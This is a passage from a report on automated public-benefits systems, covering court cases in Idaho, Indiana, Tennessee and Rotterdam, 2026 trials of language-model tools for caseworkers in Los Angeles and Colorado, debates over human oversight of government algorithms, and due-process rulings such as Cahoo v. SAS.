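Officials estimated that the tool would set too low a budget for 10% to 15% of participants, or roughly 360 to 540 of about 3,600. When staff reconsidered budgets by hand, they raised 62% of them. The reconsidered budgets may have been the most doubtful ones, but a rate that high called for an investigation. Instead, the state abolished the reconsideration process. Officials also knew that they should recalculate the tool every year but never did. A programme manager testified that the state had intended to test the tool but had stopped on legal advice during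 the lawsuit.

The state pointed out that the average participant spent less than the authorised budget. The judge replied that "averages do not negate specifics", since hundreds of people could still have budgets that were too small. He ruled that the tool's unreliability arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, and ordered the state to improve the tool and test it regularly.

Limited funding was also part of the problem. The participants' lawyer told Courthouse News that the disabled population was growing but the budget was not, although he was unsure whether the state had used the calculation to save money. A fairer formula can divide a fixed budget better, but it can't increase it.

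An earlier court order had restored more than $16 million in assistance, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*. Under the later settlement, the state agreed to write down what people must show to get a higher budget and to let people copy their own assessment records, according to National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. In 2024, eight years after the ruling, the court appointed a special master, an outsider who manages part of a case for a judge, to speed up the process, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

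### Indiana: a contract to replace caseworkers

Indiana's leaders wanted to rebuild the whole welfare operation. *Outsourced & Automated* (Fergusson, 2023), written for the privacy group EPIC, quotes the state's politicians calling public benefits "irretrievably broken, wasteful, and fraudulent". In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year contract with IBM worth about $1.3 billion.

From October 2007, people in the first counties applied by phone or online instead of seeing their own caseworker. They faxed documents to a central office, where staff scanned and queued them. Whoever was free took the next task, so nobody was responsible for a whole case. If a document went missing or someone missed a phone appointment, the agency could refuse the application for "failure to cooperate". The state stopped expanding the system after it reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties, and cancelled the contract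 in October 2009.

In *Automating Inequality* (2018), Virginia Eubanks counted more than a million refused applications between 2006 and 2008, 54% more than in the previous three years. Not all of the increase came from the new system, because the count includes the months before it opened and the recession was adding applicants by 2008. Eubanks also describes Omega Young, who lost Medicaid after missing a phone appointment because she was in hospital with cancer. Young died in March 2009 and won her appeal the next day.

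County offices, applicants and state managers could see the delays, and complaints from applicants and legislators brought them to public attention. In *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), the Indiana Supreme Court ruled that the refusal letters were unconstitutional because they did not explain what applicants had failed to provide.

The state and IBM sued each other. IBM blamed the recession, floods in 2008 and extra work the state had added. In 2012 the trial judge awarded IBM $52 million but blamed both parties, describing "misguided government policy and overzealous corporate ambition". The state supreme court ruled in 2016 that IBM had seriously breached the contract. In 2017 a different trial judge set the state's damages at $128 million, before subtracting what the state still owed IBM. The supreme court upheld that figure in 2019, and the damages went to the state rather than to the people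 it had refused.

### Tennessee: lost markers and merged families

TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme, covers about 1.7 million people. Its old computers could not decide who was eligible. The replacement, the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System (TEDS), opened statewide in May 2019 and often approved cases overnight without human involvement. Like MiDAS, TEDS uses fixed rules. Before the pandemic, TennCare handled about 100,000 renewals and 200,000 other rechecks a month, so even an uncommon fault could affect many people.

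Thirty-five children and adults sued in 2020. After a five-day trial, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee described several kinds of fault in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2024).

Some of the errors were in the data. Medicaid has dozens of eligibility categories with different income limits. People who used to receive Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal payment for disabled and elderly people with little money, can often stay on Medicaid under special rules that ignore part of their income. TEDS could recognise them only if their records carried the right marker, and for months after the launch it did not load the markers reliably. TennCare did not fully fix the problem for two of the categories until April 2023. TEDS put one of the people affected, Michael Hill, in a category that ignored too little of his income, calculated that he was over the limit and began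 to end his coverage.

TennCare also made mistakes when it moved its old records. It merged DiJuana Davis's family with another one because the two had the same case number in the old system. TEDS then sent her letters to the wrong address and, when she did not reply, ended coverage for her and her five children in August 2019. A call-centre worker wrongly told her that all she could do was apply again. She lost her place for an operation that TennCare had already approved. By the time she had coverage again, she was pregnant and could not have the operation, and she had complications that it would have prevented. TennCare had no way to identify other families it had sorted wrongly, so it relied on them to complain.

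Staff also made mistakes. Patrick Guyton's marker was missing from its usual place on the screen, and the employee handling his case did not look elsewhere. His mother had faxed proof of his eligibility and had written an explanation in the margin of a form at the call centre's suggestion. TennCare still sent a letter ending his coverage, but reversed the decision on appeal.

More than 179,000 people received letters that cited a 95-page set of regulations instead of the rule that applied to them. Kimberly Hagan, the official in charge of eligibility, admitted that federal law required a specific citation. The agency had known this for more than three years but had put other changes first. It also told people in its letters that it had checked whether they qualified for different kinds of coverage. The judge called that untrue for the categories TEDS could not reliably assess.

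Appeals gave TennCare continuing evidence of problems. Between March 2019 and October 2022 people filed 88,604 appeals on time, and the agency settled 84% of them (74,629) in the person's favour without a hearing. This is not an error rate, because some people became eligible on paper only when they supplied a missing document during the appeal. But a share that high means something earlier in the process was failing, whether in the software, the letters or the paperwork. Restoring coverage later did not undo the harm. Carlissa Caudill, who has severe lung disease, avoided treatment during the two months when TennCare wrongly refused to cover her.

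TennCare argued that TEDS was designed to check every category, and that the errors came from inaccurate data, workers' mistakes or other defects. It had received some bad data from the Social Security Administration, which it began to double-check in 2020. The judge accepted that TEDS depended on its inputs but held the agency responsible for them, writing that "TennCare cannot divorce itself from TEDS or its workers". TennCare (2024) also defended closing 5,767 appeals without a hearing, arguing that they raised no factual dispute that could change the result. The judge ruled this policy illegal. TennCare (2024) had also argued that none of the plaintiffs had standing to seek an order against it.

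The plaintiffs lost on some points. The judge excluded their expert on disability access and did not require TennCare to explain in every letter why a person did not qualify under each of its 40 or more categories.

Judge Crenshaw ruled that TennCare was liable but did not set a remedy. He told the two sides to try mediation in person twice and gave them up to four months to draw up a plan, according to NCLEJ's *Federal court*. In September 2024 he confirmed that nobody could appeal until he entered a final judgment (Crenshaw 2024). If the talks fail, he will hold a hearing on what TennCare must do, according to *A.M.C. v. Smith, Middle District of Tennessee* by the Tennessee Justice Center, which represents the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs have not asked for damages.

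### Rotterdam: a score for suspicion

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for incorrect payments. The consultancy Accenture developed the first version. The model used 315 pieces of information about a person to produce a score between 0 and 1, and the city investigated people with high scores.

In March 2023 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published a reconstruction of the model. The city had given the journalists the model and its code, and the files also turned out to contain the training data, which covered 12,707 earlier investigations. The inputs included age, sex, neighbourhood, command of Dutch, details of past relationships and caseworkers' personal impressions. By changing one characteristic at a time and comparing the scores, the journalists found that being a woman,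 having children or speaking little Dutch could move a person up the ranking. The model was only slightly better than picking people at random.

Much of this came from the training data. The model learned only about people Rotterdam had already investigated, and the city had not chosen them at random. The records also did not separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes, so someone who struggled with a Dutch form could look like someone who lied on it.

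Rotterdam's own auditors warned about possible bias in 2021, and the city stopped using the model that year. The score alone did not end anyone's benefit, because an investigator had to find something wrong first, but people it wrongly flagged still had their finances and private lives investigated. Rotterdam let outsiders examine its model, which few governments have done. Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer score for the same job.

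### Would it have failed on paper?

| Case | Wrong rule or code | Wrong data | Biased model | Defective notice | Staff cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | Groups set hours too rigidly; errors for some conditions | Not shown | Not shown | Too little public notice of the new formula | Nurses lost their say over hours |
| Idaho | No yearly recalculation | 79% of records unused; one region underrepresented | Nobody tested for it | No reason given for cuts | State ended reconsideration by staff |
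| Indiana | Missing papers treated as refusal to cooperate | Documents lost or misfiled | No model | No explanation of what was missing | Call centres replaced local caseworkers |
| Tennessee | Faults in rules for some categories | Markers not loaded; families merged | No model | Whole rulebook cited; checks overstated | Not a main cause |
| Rotterdam | Not the main cause | Past investigations, not a random sample | Yes | Not tested in court | Not a main cause |

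All four American cases involved a defective notice, though this may partly be because they came to light through the courts. People in the United States have a stronger legal claim to a proper explanation than to an accurate formula, so lawyers look for bad notices and judges rule on them. A state with a poor formula and clear notices might never have been sued.

Indiana's system would have failed even with paper files, because nobody was in charge of a case and a lost document counted against the applicant. Tennessee's 95-page citation and its restrictions on hearings, which managers chose, would also have failed on paper. Arkansas could have cut the same hours with a printed chart, and Idaho's calculation would have produced equally bad results by hand.

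Tennessee's missing markers and merged households are different because they are software and data faults. A caseworker who knew Davis's family would probably have noticed that the system had merged it with another. Rotterdam's score is also a software failure, although investigators who picked people by instinct might have shown the same prejudices less consistently. In both places, the computer's main effect was to repeat a mistake across thousands of cases before anyone looked at one.

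National governments have made similar mistakes. Australia's Robodebt scheme spread people's yearly income evenly across fortnights, much as MiDAS averaged quarterly wages, and claimed unlawful debts from hundreds of thousands of people. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded crippling repayments.

### What the vendors answered for

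In Tennessee the plaintiffs sued TennCare's director, not Deloitte, although Deloitte designed TEDS and still maintains it. Hagan had the final say on the design, so the choice of defendant is fair under the rules. But it also means that a company can build a faulty system without having to defend its work in court. Indiana sued IBM and recovered money, but for the state's own losses under the contract. In Michigan, claimants sued contractors directly.

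Vendors sell similar products to many states. Fergusson names nine states, including California, New York and Ohio, that used Deloitte's unemployment insurance system, uFACTS, to screen claims. The list wrongly includes Michigan, which was still using MiDAS. For Medicaid and related programmes, KFF Health News reported in 2024 that 25 states had hired Deloitte to build or run eligibility systems. A Deloitte executive told the outlet that the states own these systems and decide on the policies behind them. Fergusson also found that Thomson Reuters' fraud detection product was available to 42 states, though not all of them necessarily use it.

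When many agencies buy the same product, errors could be easier to fix, because other states can learn from a fault that one state finds. But according to Fergusson, vendors routinely use trade secret law and contract terms to keep technical details private, even when releasing them could reduce harm. Agencies that share a supplier also share its security risks. In 2021 an employee of a Deloitte subcontractor in Ohio removed fraud flags from unemployment claims for money, and she still had access after the subcontractor fired her.

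However, much of the damage in Tennessee came from the state's own old records, and such a fault would not spread to other states through shared code. Each new customer has to move its own files and can make its own mistakes in doing so.

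## Do caseworkers decide better with AI, and do they catch its mistakes?

Many of the newer AI tools for benefits offices leave the decision to a caseworker. This protects claimants only if the caseworker notices when the software is wrong. Michigan's 44% reversal rate for findings that investigators had handled is a reason to doubt that caseworkers reliably notice.

Two randomised trials published in March 2026 tested language-model tools that advise staff or draft text for them. In Los Angeles, good advice from a simulated chatbot raised caseworkers' accuracy on difficult food aid questions from 49% to 76%, but wrong advice led them to miss many questions they would otherwise have got right. In Colorado, unemployment adjudicators liked their AI assistant, but the researchers found no measurable gain in speed or quality from using it.

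### The Los Angeles trial

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit groups that help people apply for benefits. These caseworkers advise clients but do not decide cases. They had an average of about four years' experience. Caseworkers like them often must know the rules of a dozen or more programmes, so few become experts in any one.

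Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. Each question came with a card describing an imaginary client's age, sex, citizenship, disability status and type of work. To make the questions difficult but realistic, the researchers had a language model write them about errors that SNAP's quality reviewers often find. Two experts in SNAP quality control confirmed each answer. Someone guessing would have scored 20–25%.

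A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a suggested answer, displayed bit by bit as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers had collected right and wrong answers from OpenAI's models beforehand and, with the experts' help, had picked the most useful right answer to each question and the most plausible wrong one where they had any. They then set how many wrong answers each person would see, from none to 21 out of 45, to imitate chatbots that were 100% to 53% accurate. Because the trial measures how people respond to advice of a given quality, its results should stay useful for longer than those from a test of one particular model.

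The control group got 49% right. Caseworkers whose chatbots were 53–73% accurate got 57% right, those whose chatbots were 80–93% accurate got 73%, and those whose chatbots were 96–100% accurate got 76%. The typical answer took 37 seconds with the chatbot's advice and 38 without it.

These averages don't show the effect of wrong advice. On 35 of the questions, some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, some saw the right one and some saw none. They answered correctly 38% of the time without a suggestion, 73% with the right one and 18.5% with a wrong one. The paper's text gives the loss from a wrong suggestion as 18 percentage points, but its detailed results show 19.5. On the four easy questions among the 35, wrong advice cut accuracy from 75% to 30%.

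The answers to some questions depended on the client's circumstances. Travel to a medical appointment, for instance, is deductible for a client who is over 60 or has a disability, but not for other adults. Caseworkers got 33% of these questions right unaided, 68% after a correct suggestion and 7% after a wrong one. The trial had only four such questions, so the percentages are rough. But real cases have many details like these, and it is easy to accept a fluent answer that overlooks one.

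### How accurate does a chatbot have to be?

The trial's results make it possible to estimate the accuracy at which a chatbot's help and harm cancel out. Suppose a chatbot is right on a share *p* of the questions. Caseworkers then score *r* (their accuracy after a right suggestion) on that share and *w* (their accuracy after a wrong one) on the rest, so their average is *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *w*. The chatbot neither helps nor harms when this average equals *u*, their accuracy without any advice. Solving for *p* gives:

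*p* = (*u* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*)

For the 35 questions together, that is (38 − 18.5) / (72.9 − 18.5), or 36%. This share varies greatly with the difficulty of the question.

| Questions | Number | Right without advice | Right after correct advice | Right after wrong advice | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compared | 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |
| Easy | 4 | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
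| Medium | 11 | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 20 | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

When caseworkers already know the answer, a chatbot can do little to improve their accuracy but could lower it a lot. On hard questions, caseworkers get few answers right on their own, so even poor advice helps on average.

The calculation assumes that caseworkers react to a suggestion in the same way whether the chatbot is usually right or usually wrong. This held within the range the trial tested, where the chatbot's overall accuracy made no difference once the researchers accounted for whether a particular suggestion was right. But the break-even points for hard questions and for all 35 together are well below 53%, the accuracy of the worst chatbot in the trial, and people might stop listening to a chatbot that was wrong two times in three. The calculation also assumes that a chatbot's errors are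 spread evenly across each group of questions and that every wrong answer does equal harm, although telling an eligible family not to apply is worse than asking them for a document they don't need to provide.

The easy row is the least certain because it depends on four questions. The researchers also sorted questions by how well the control group did on them. That group had only 31 people, so some questions will have looked easy by luck, which exaggerates what people would have scored unaided and biases the 81% upward. But among caseworkers who passed an attention check, the break-even point on easy questions is higher, at 86%, and the overall figure is 35%.

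The 35 questions were harder than the rest of the test, so 36% is too low for the whole test. Gosciak and colleagues also fitted a line to all 125 caseworkers' scores on all 45 questions. According to that line, a chatbot changes a caseworker's score by −27.3 points plus 0.565 points for each percentage point of the chatbot's accuracy, so a chatbot that is about 48% accurate has no effect. That fits the finding that even the worst chatbots helped a little.

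The break-even point is probably higher still for the staff who decide cases. State eligibility workers have more training in SNAP and cover fewer programmes, so they would find more of their daily questions easy. An agency could reasonably expect a break-even point nearer 80% than 40% on routine work.

Nava, a company that builds software for public agencies, has made a real chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles, and its accuracy is close to that level. It answered 85% of the trial's multiple-choice questions correctly, 76–82% of those in the sets the caseworkers took, and 76% when the researchers removed the answer options. At 76% accuracy, the table implies that caseworkers' scores would rise from 22% to about 55% on hard questions and slip from 75% to 72% on easy ones. At 85%, they would gain two points on easy questions. A real chatbot probably makes fewer of its mistakes on easy questions,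 which would help. The trial used wrong suggestions for only four of the 30 or so easy questions, partly because the models did not produce wrong answers to every question. An agency could check this by measuring a chatbot's accuracy separately on the questions its staff already answer well.

### Too much trust and too little

Caseworkers with a perfect chatbot could have scored 100% by copying it, but they fell far short, getting only 65% of hard questions right. Scores began to lag behind the chatbot's accuracy once it reached about 80%, and the gap became wide above 90%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and argue that, as chatbots improve, people failing to use correct advice will be a much larger problem than people following wrong advice.

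In the trial, both problems arose because caseworkers could not tell good advice from bad. On average, they guessed that their chatbot was right about 76% of the time, but their guesses had almost no relation to its true accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). They said they followed about 70% of its suggestions, and the share they accepted did not vary much with the chatbot's quality. How often a caseworker had agreed with the chatbot so far predicted well whether they would agree next time.

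Telling staff to trust the chatbot more would therefore raise scores when it was right and lead staff into more errors when it was wrong. Warning them about its limits would do the reverse, and Gosciak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which warnings did little good or made people doubt accurate information. To reduce both kinds of error, caseworkers need a way to check individual answers. Nava's chatbot quotes and links to passages from the policy manual. The simulated chatbot in the trial did not, and the researchers asked participants not to look anything up, so the trial may make people seem worse at catching mistakes than they would be at their desks. But looking things up takes time, and 37% of the trial's participants failed the attention check.

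The trial doesn't support removing caseworkers, even though they made the best chatbots' answers worse. The researchers invented the chatbots that scored 96–100%, and the real one scored 76% on open questions, about what caseworkers with good advice scored on multiple-choice ones. Each test question also had one right answer and included the client's circumstances, but establishing those circumstances is the hard part of much benefits work.

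### Colorado: better than last year's work, but not better than colleagues

An unemployment adjudicator who needs to know why someone left a job sends follow-up questions to the worker, the employer or both. This is called fact-finding, and a badly chosen question can lead to another round of letters and further delay for the claimant. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, built and tested an assistant for this task with Colorado's labour department and the US Department of Labor. They had observed that many adjudicators kept spreadsheets of stock questions, which they pasted into the case system and edited by hand.

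The assistant used two language models. One read the claim and suggested topics to ask about, such as an accusation that the worker had fallen asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator chose among the topics and could add instructions. The second model then wrote questions, which the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to. Claims contain private information that could not leave the state's secure system, so the researchers used small open models that could run inside it. They trained the models on questions from adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced. These models are much weaker than today's best, so the trial is little evidence of what a newer model would do.

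Eight adjudicators worked through a pool of 200 past claims in which someone had quit a job. Each did ten a week, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. Four adjudicators received each claim, two with the tool and two without, and the study produced 788 drafts in all. Six people from the agency's quality assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them. They compared drafts by adjudicators with the tool, drafts by adjudicators without it, unedited drafts from the models, and the questionnaires the agency had actually sent.

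All eight adjudicators called the tool useful and six said they would use it regularly, but only half thought it saved time. The measured saving averaged four seconds per draft, which is indistinguishable from zero. The tool helped with simple claims by quickly confirming that there was little to ask, but on complicated ones, editing took up the time saved on drafting. Reviewers did not clearly prefer the drafts adjudicators wrote with the tool to those they wrote alone. The AI-assisted questionnaires were also slightly longer, averaging 4.3 questions instead of 3.8, which means more work for the person answering unless the extra questions prevent another round.

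In 54% of comparisons, reviewers preferred the models' unedited drafts to the questionnaires the agency had really sent, and in 31% they preferred the old questionnaires. With only 90 comparisons, that result falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.1). Adjudicators in the trial's control group, who worked without AI, also beat the old questionnaires, by 56% to 26%. The old questionnaires were therefore a weak baseline, and an agency that compared the tool only with its own past work would have seen a success even though staff in the trial also improved on that work without AI.

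Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for why the control group did so well. The agency chose the participants, who may have been better than the average adjudicator. The trial also removed the pressure of a backlog and put each claim's details on a single screen, which gave participants time and information that staff seldom have. And people often take more care when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). An agency could provide some of these benefits, such as the single screen, without buying a language model.

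The control group was also an imperfect stand-in for a normal office. Magesh and colleagues argue that the models perform about as well as an experienced adjudicator under ideal conditions, so they should help in a crisis, when claims pile up and offices hire many beginners. That is plausible, but reviewers preferred unaided adjudicators' drafts to the models' unedited ones, which counts somewhat against it. The trial had no backlog and no group of beginners, so it could not test the idea directly. Nobody sent the draft questionnaires to claimants, so the trial also could not show whether better questions would have led to faster or more accurate determinations.

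The tool may have made the work more consistent. Two adjudicators said it often suggested topics they would have missed. Their unaided drafts were weaker than their colleagues', but the difference disappeared when they used the tool. Reviewers strongly preferred what these two wrote with AI. Magesh and colleagues take this as a sign that AI could help less experienced staff, but the finding depends on only two people, and the study grouped participants by their answers to a survey after using the tool, not by experience.

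The Colorado adjudicators handled the AI's drafts better than the Los Angeles caseworkers handled the chatbot's answers. They sent on 22% of the drafts unchanged and almost completely discarded only 1%. Reviewers clearly preferred the edited drafts to the models' originals. One likely reason the adjudicators did better is that they were specialists with the whole claim in front of them, so they could see from the file when a question was irrelevant. A caseworker who has forgotten a rule about deductions cannot tell from the chatbot's answer that it is wrong. The Colorado researchers did not plant errors in the drafts, so their trial cannot show how many serious mistakes the adjudicators would have missed.

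### What happens when using the tool is optional

In both trials, researchers put the AI in front of people, whereas in an ordinary office a caseworker has to decide to open it. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot among 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. Nava built the chatbot and ran the evaluation with researchers from Georgetown University and Cornell Tech, several of whom also worked on the simulated trial.

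About 65% of the caseworkers with access used the chatbot. They asked it an average of 14 questions each, about one a week, and use fell as the pilot went on. Use was higher where managers kept encouraging it and colleagues helped each other, and at sites that processed many clients quickly. The chatbot's answers were easier to read than the policy manuals but still required a 10th- to 12th-grade reading level, above the recommended 8th grade.

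Nava PBC has also published the reasons caseworkers gave for stopping or never starting to use the tool. Some checked people's eligibility only once or twice a month and forgot it existed. Others thought they already knew the answer, or were used to checking official websites. Some worried that the rules might be out of date and wanted to see when each answer was last updated. That concern is sensible, because a date would give caseworkers one of the few quick ways to judge whether to trust an answer.

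Chen and colleagues also report that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%. The estimate appears to come from the simulated trial, where accuracy rose by an average of 21 points from a base of 49, a relative gain of about 44%. The pilot could not have produced a benefit of that size in daily work if people used the tool once a week. It is also unclear whether the chatbot made the job less stressful or easier to learn, because the sample was small and few people answered the final survey. A summary in the Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* nevertheless says that the tool "reduced learning costs", which Chen and colleagues do not claim.

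### When workers did catch the machine's errors

The best evidence that staff can spot bad output comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Workers on its child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. They have the caller's account and hundreds of pieces of data about the family, such as criminal records and earlier contact with child welfare. Because nobody can go through all that data during a call, the county introduced a risk score that condenses it into one number. The county's guidelines strongly encourage an investigation when the score is very high.

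For a time, a technical fault made the system miscalculate some inputs, and workers saw wrong scores without being told. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They sent cases for investigation despite low scores when other information gave them reason to. A summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* stresses that workers could still look up the correct information in the county's data systems.

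This study relied on an accident rather than a randomised trial, and it measured what workers did with wrong scores, not whether the children were better off. The Allegheny workers could compare the score with a caller's story and accurate records. Michigan's investigators worked from the same averaged wages as the software, and the Los Angeles caseworkers had only their memory. The jobs and tools differed in many other ways, but the pattern suggests that a human check works best when the reviewer has evidence that did not come through the machine. An agency can provide such evidence, for example by showing a caseworker the payslips beside the income figure that the software took from them.

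Staff can also work around a tool they distrust in less visible ways. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which child welfare workers changed the information they entered to get a different result. This may protect the family, but it puts false data in the records and keeps managers from learning that the tool is faulty.

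Moon and colleagues' own study, at a large Canadian child welfare agency, used language models to track families' progress towards agreed goals through caseworkers' notes. The models could help show whether a case was on course, but they missed developments that only someone with social work training would recognise. Staff most wanted help with cases involving such developments.

### Do rules that require human oversight make things worse?

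Green (2022) argues that people often cannot provide the oversight that policies on government algorithms require. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* reviews 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasise that staff keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

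Green finds problems with all three approaches. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Giving people discretion to override algorithms does not reliably help either, because they tend to do so in the wrong cases. American judges, for example, have often rejected recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates, and some treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Policies that require "meaningful" oversight usually expect reviewers to understand the system and not depend on it. But Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more, and others in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check.

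Green then argues that if people cannot catch the errors, requiring human review makes a flawed system look safe enough for agencies to use and shifts blame to the staff who use it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the officers who had relied on it. Agencies can promote a tool as better than their staff and then, when someone criticises it, point to the same staff as the safeguard. Green's examples include Allegheny County, which defended its score by saying that workers were willing to use their discretion.

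Allegheny is also a counterexample to Green's argument, because the county's defence there was partly true. Green acknowledges the study but cites a larger body of evidence that points the other way. Colorado is a second counterexample, since adjudicators there improved on what the models wrote. Much of Green's evidence comes from risk scores, facial recognition and laboratory experiments, in which a reviewer sees a number or a match and has little to compare it with. A drafted question or summary is easier to check against a file. The Los Angeles trial supports Green, however. The chatbot's suggestions were in plain English, and caseworkers still followed wrong ones on questions they would often have answered correctly alone.

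Another reply is that governments should improve oversight instead of giving up on it. Green agrees that some improvement is possible, and mentions requiring written reasons for overrides and asking people to make a provisional decision before they see the machine's, which has worked in experiments. But he doubts that these measures can solve the problem. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, and they then ask the same staff to judge when it is wrong, which can be harder than making the decision themselves. That describes the hard questions in Los Angeles well, since caseworkers who got 22% right unaided could not be expected to check a chatbot's answers. It fits Allegheny less well, because workers there only had to notice that the model's number did not match the family's record, which did not require predicting better than the model.

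Green also argues that even perfect oversight would help governments justify tools they should not use at all. This argument is stronger for police facial recognition than for food aid. A state has to decide every SNAP application somehow, and a tool that helped staff read payslips correctly would not be unjust in itself. Green's objection would apply to a system like Rotterdam's, which singled people out for investigation partly because of their sex or command of Dutch.

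Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would publish evidence that the tool suits the decision and that the people meant to supervise it can do so. The public or an elected body would then have to approve it. The Los Angeles trial is close to the test he has in mind, because it tested whether real caseworkers could tell good advice from bad before anyone relied on them to do so.

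Trials are hard to run because they take staff time. Colorado had to take adjudicators off a backlog for its trial and still had only eight participants, too few to settle whether the tool helps beginners. A small county could not run even a trial of that size. States that buy similar products could share the work, though their staff and caseloads differ enough that a result from one state might not hold in another. An easier check, which any agency could run, would be to slip some cases with known errors into the ordinary queue and count how many of the errors reviewers catch.

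Green also suggests deciding how much human involvement a task needs by asking whether the decision calls for judgement and whether the algorithm has earned trust in rigorous tests. If the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm is reliable, he would let the algorithm do most of the work, and he warns that too much human intervention could make the results worse. Calculating a monthly income from two payslips is this kind of task, if the software reads them correctly. If the decision needs judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would leave it entirely to people. MiDAS falls into this second group, because it used wages it had averaged to infer that claimants meant to deceive the state.

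## Can people find out about and overturn a wrong automated decision?

When software makes a mistake and the caseworker misses it, only the person affected is left to catch it. In Michigan, people appealed only about 7% of the fraud findings from the MiDAS period. When the agency re-examined the rest, it withdrew 70% of them. Those people had a legal right to a hearing, but many did not know they needed one.

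### What the Constitution requires

The Fourteenth Amendment bars states from taking a person's property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied this rule to welfare, holding that New York City could not stop a family's payments without first offering a hearing. The city had to give the family timely notice with reasons, a chance to answer in person and question witnesses, and a decision by someone impartial who relied on the evidence from the hearing. The family could bring a lawyer, but the city did not have to provide one.

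*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) concerned a man who had lost his disability benefits. The court decided that a hearing afterwards was enough for him, because disability payments did not depend on financial need and medical reports could settle most cases on paper. It weighed three factors, which courts still use:

- the importance to the person of what the government wants to take
- the risk that the existing procedure takes it by mistake, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
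- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

Courts do not put numbers on these factors, but rough numbers show how they apply to an automated fraud finding. Suppose an investigator needed three hours, at $50 an hour, to get weekly pay records from the employer of the laid-off worker who would have been billed $10,000 because her wages were averaged. The agency later reversed 85% of the findings that the software had made alone. If the investigator's check caught only one in ten of those errors, it would prevent an average of $850 in wrongful demands per case (85% × 10% × $10,000) at a cost of $150. Michigan never collected many of its penalties, so the real saving would be smaller, but the check would fail the test only if it caught almost no errors.

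### Cahoo: two rulings by the same court

The claimants in the *Cahoo* case sued agency officials personally. Officials can claim qualified immunity, a defence that protects them unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established.

The Sixth Circuit rejected that defence in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). Because the case was at an early stage, the court assumed that the facts in the complaint were true. The claimants alleged that MiDAS ended people's right to benefits as soon as it found fraud, before any hearing. The court held that, on those facts, any reasonable official would have known that the procedure was illegal, and that using a new technology was no excuse. It dismissed the claimants' other constitutional arguments, on equal protection and unreasonable seizure.

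The trial judge then refused to let the claimants sue on behalf of everyone MiDAS had accused, partly because the court would have had to find out whether each person had received a notice. The agency's failure to reach people made it harder for them to sue together. In 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that the agency's questionnaires did not tell people that it suspected them of fraud. The court thought the later determinations described the overpayment well enough but came too late, and it let the claims against two supervisors go to trial.

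The Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) reversed that decision by two votes to one. By then the evidence showed that none of the four remaining claimants had been drawing benefits when the agency accused them. They lost money months or years later, when the agency took their tax refunds or wages or refused them new benefits. Before that, it had issued notices and given them 30 days to protest, followed by several levels of appeal. *Goldberg*, by contrast, dealt with payments that a city cut off while a family depended on them. No earlier case had clearly established that Michigan's forms and appeals were inadequate for recovering money already paid, so the supervisors were immune.

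The judges did not decide whether the forms were unconstitutional. They called MiDAS "difficult to defend as a matter of policy" and said it made no sense to let a computer program decide what a claimant had intended. They also said they would have ruled the same way if staff had done everything by hand.

Unlike the majority, Judge Alice Batchelder argued in her dissent that the loss occurred with the determination, which fixed the debt and ended the person's eligibility. Patti Jo Cahoo learned of her debt from a credit report while preparing to file for bankruptcy. The majority was right that officials are personally liable only if an earlier case gave them fair warning. But its timeline describes the procedure as the agency designed it, and a 30-day window does not help someone who does not know about it. Many of the people MiDAS accused were former claimants like these four, and the 2023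 ruling leaves the law unsettled for them.

### Bauserman: the state can owe damages

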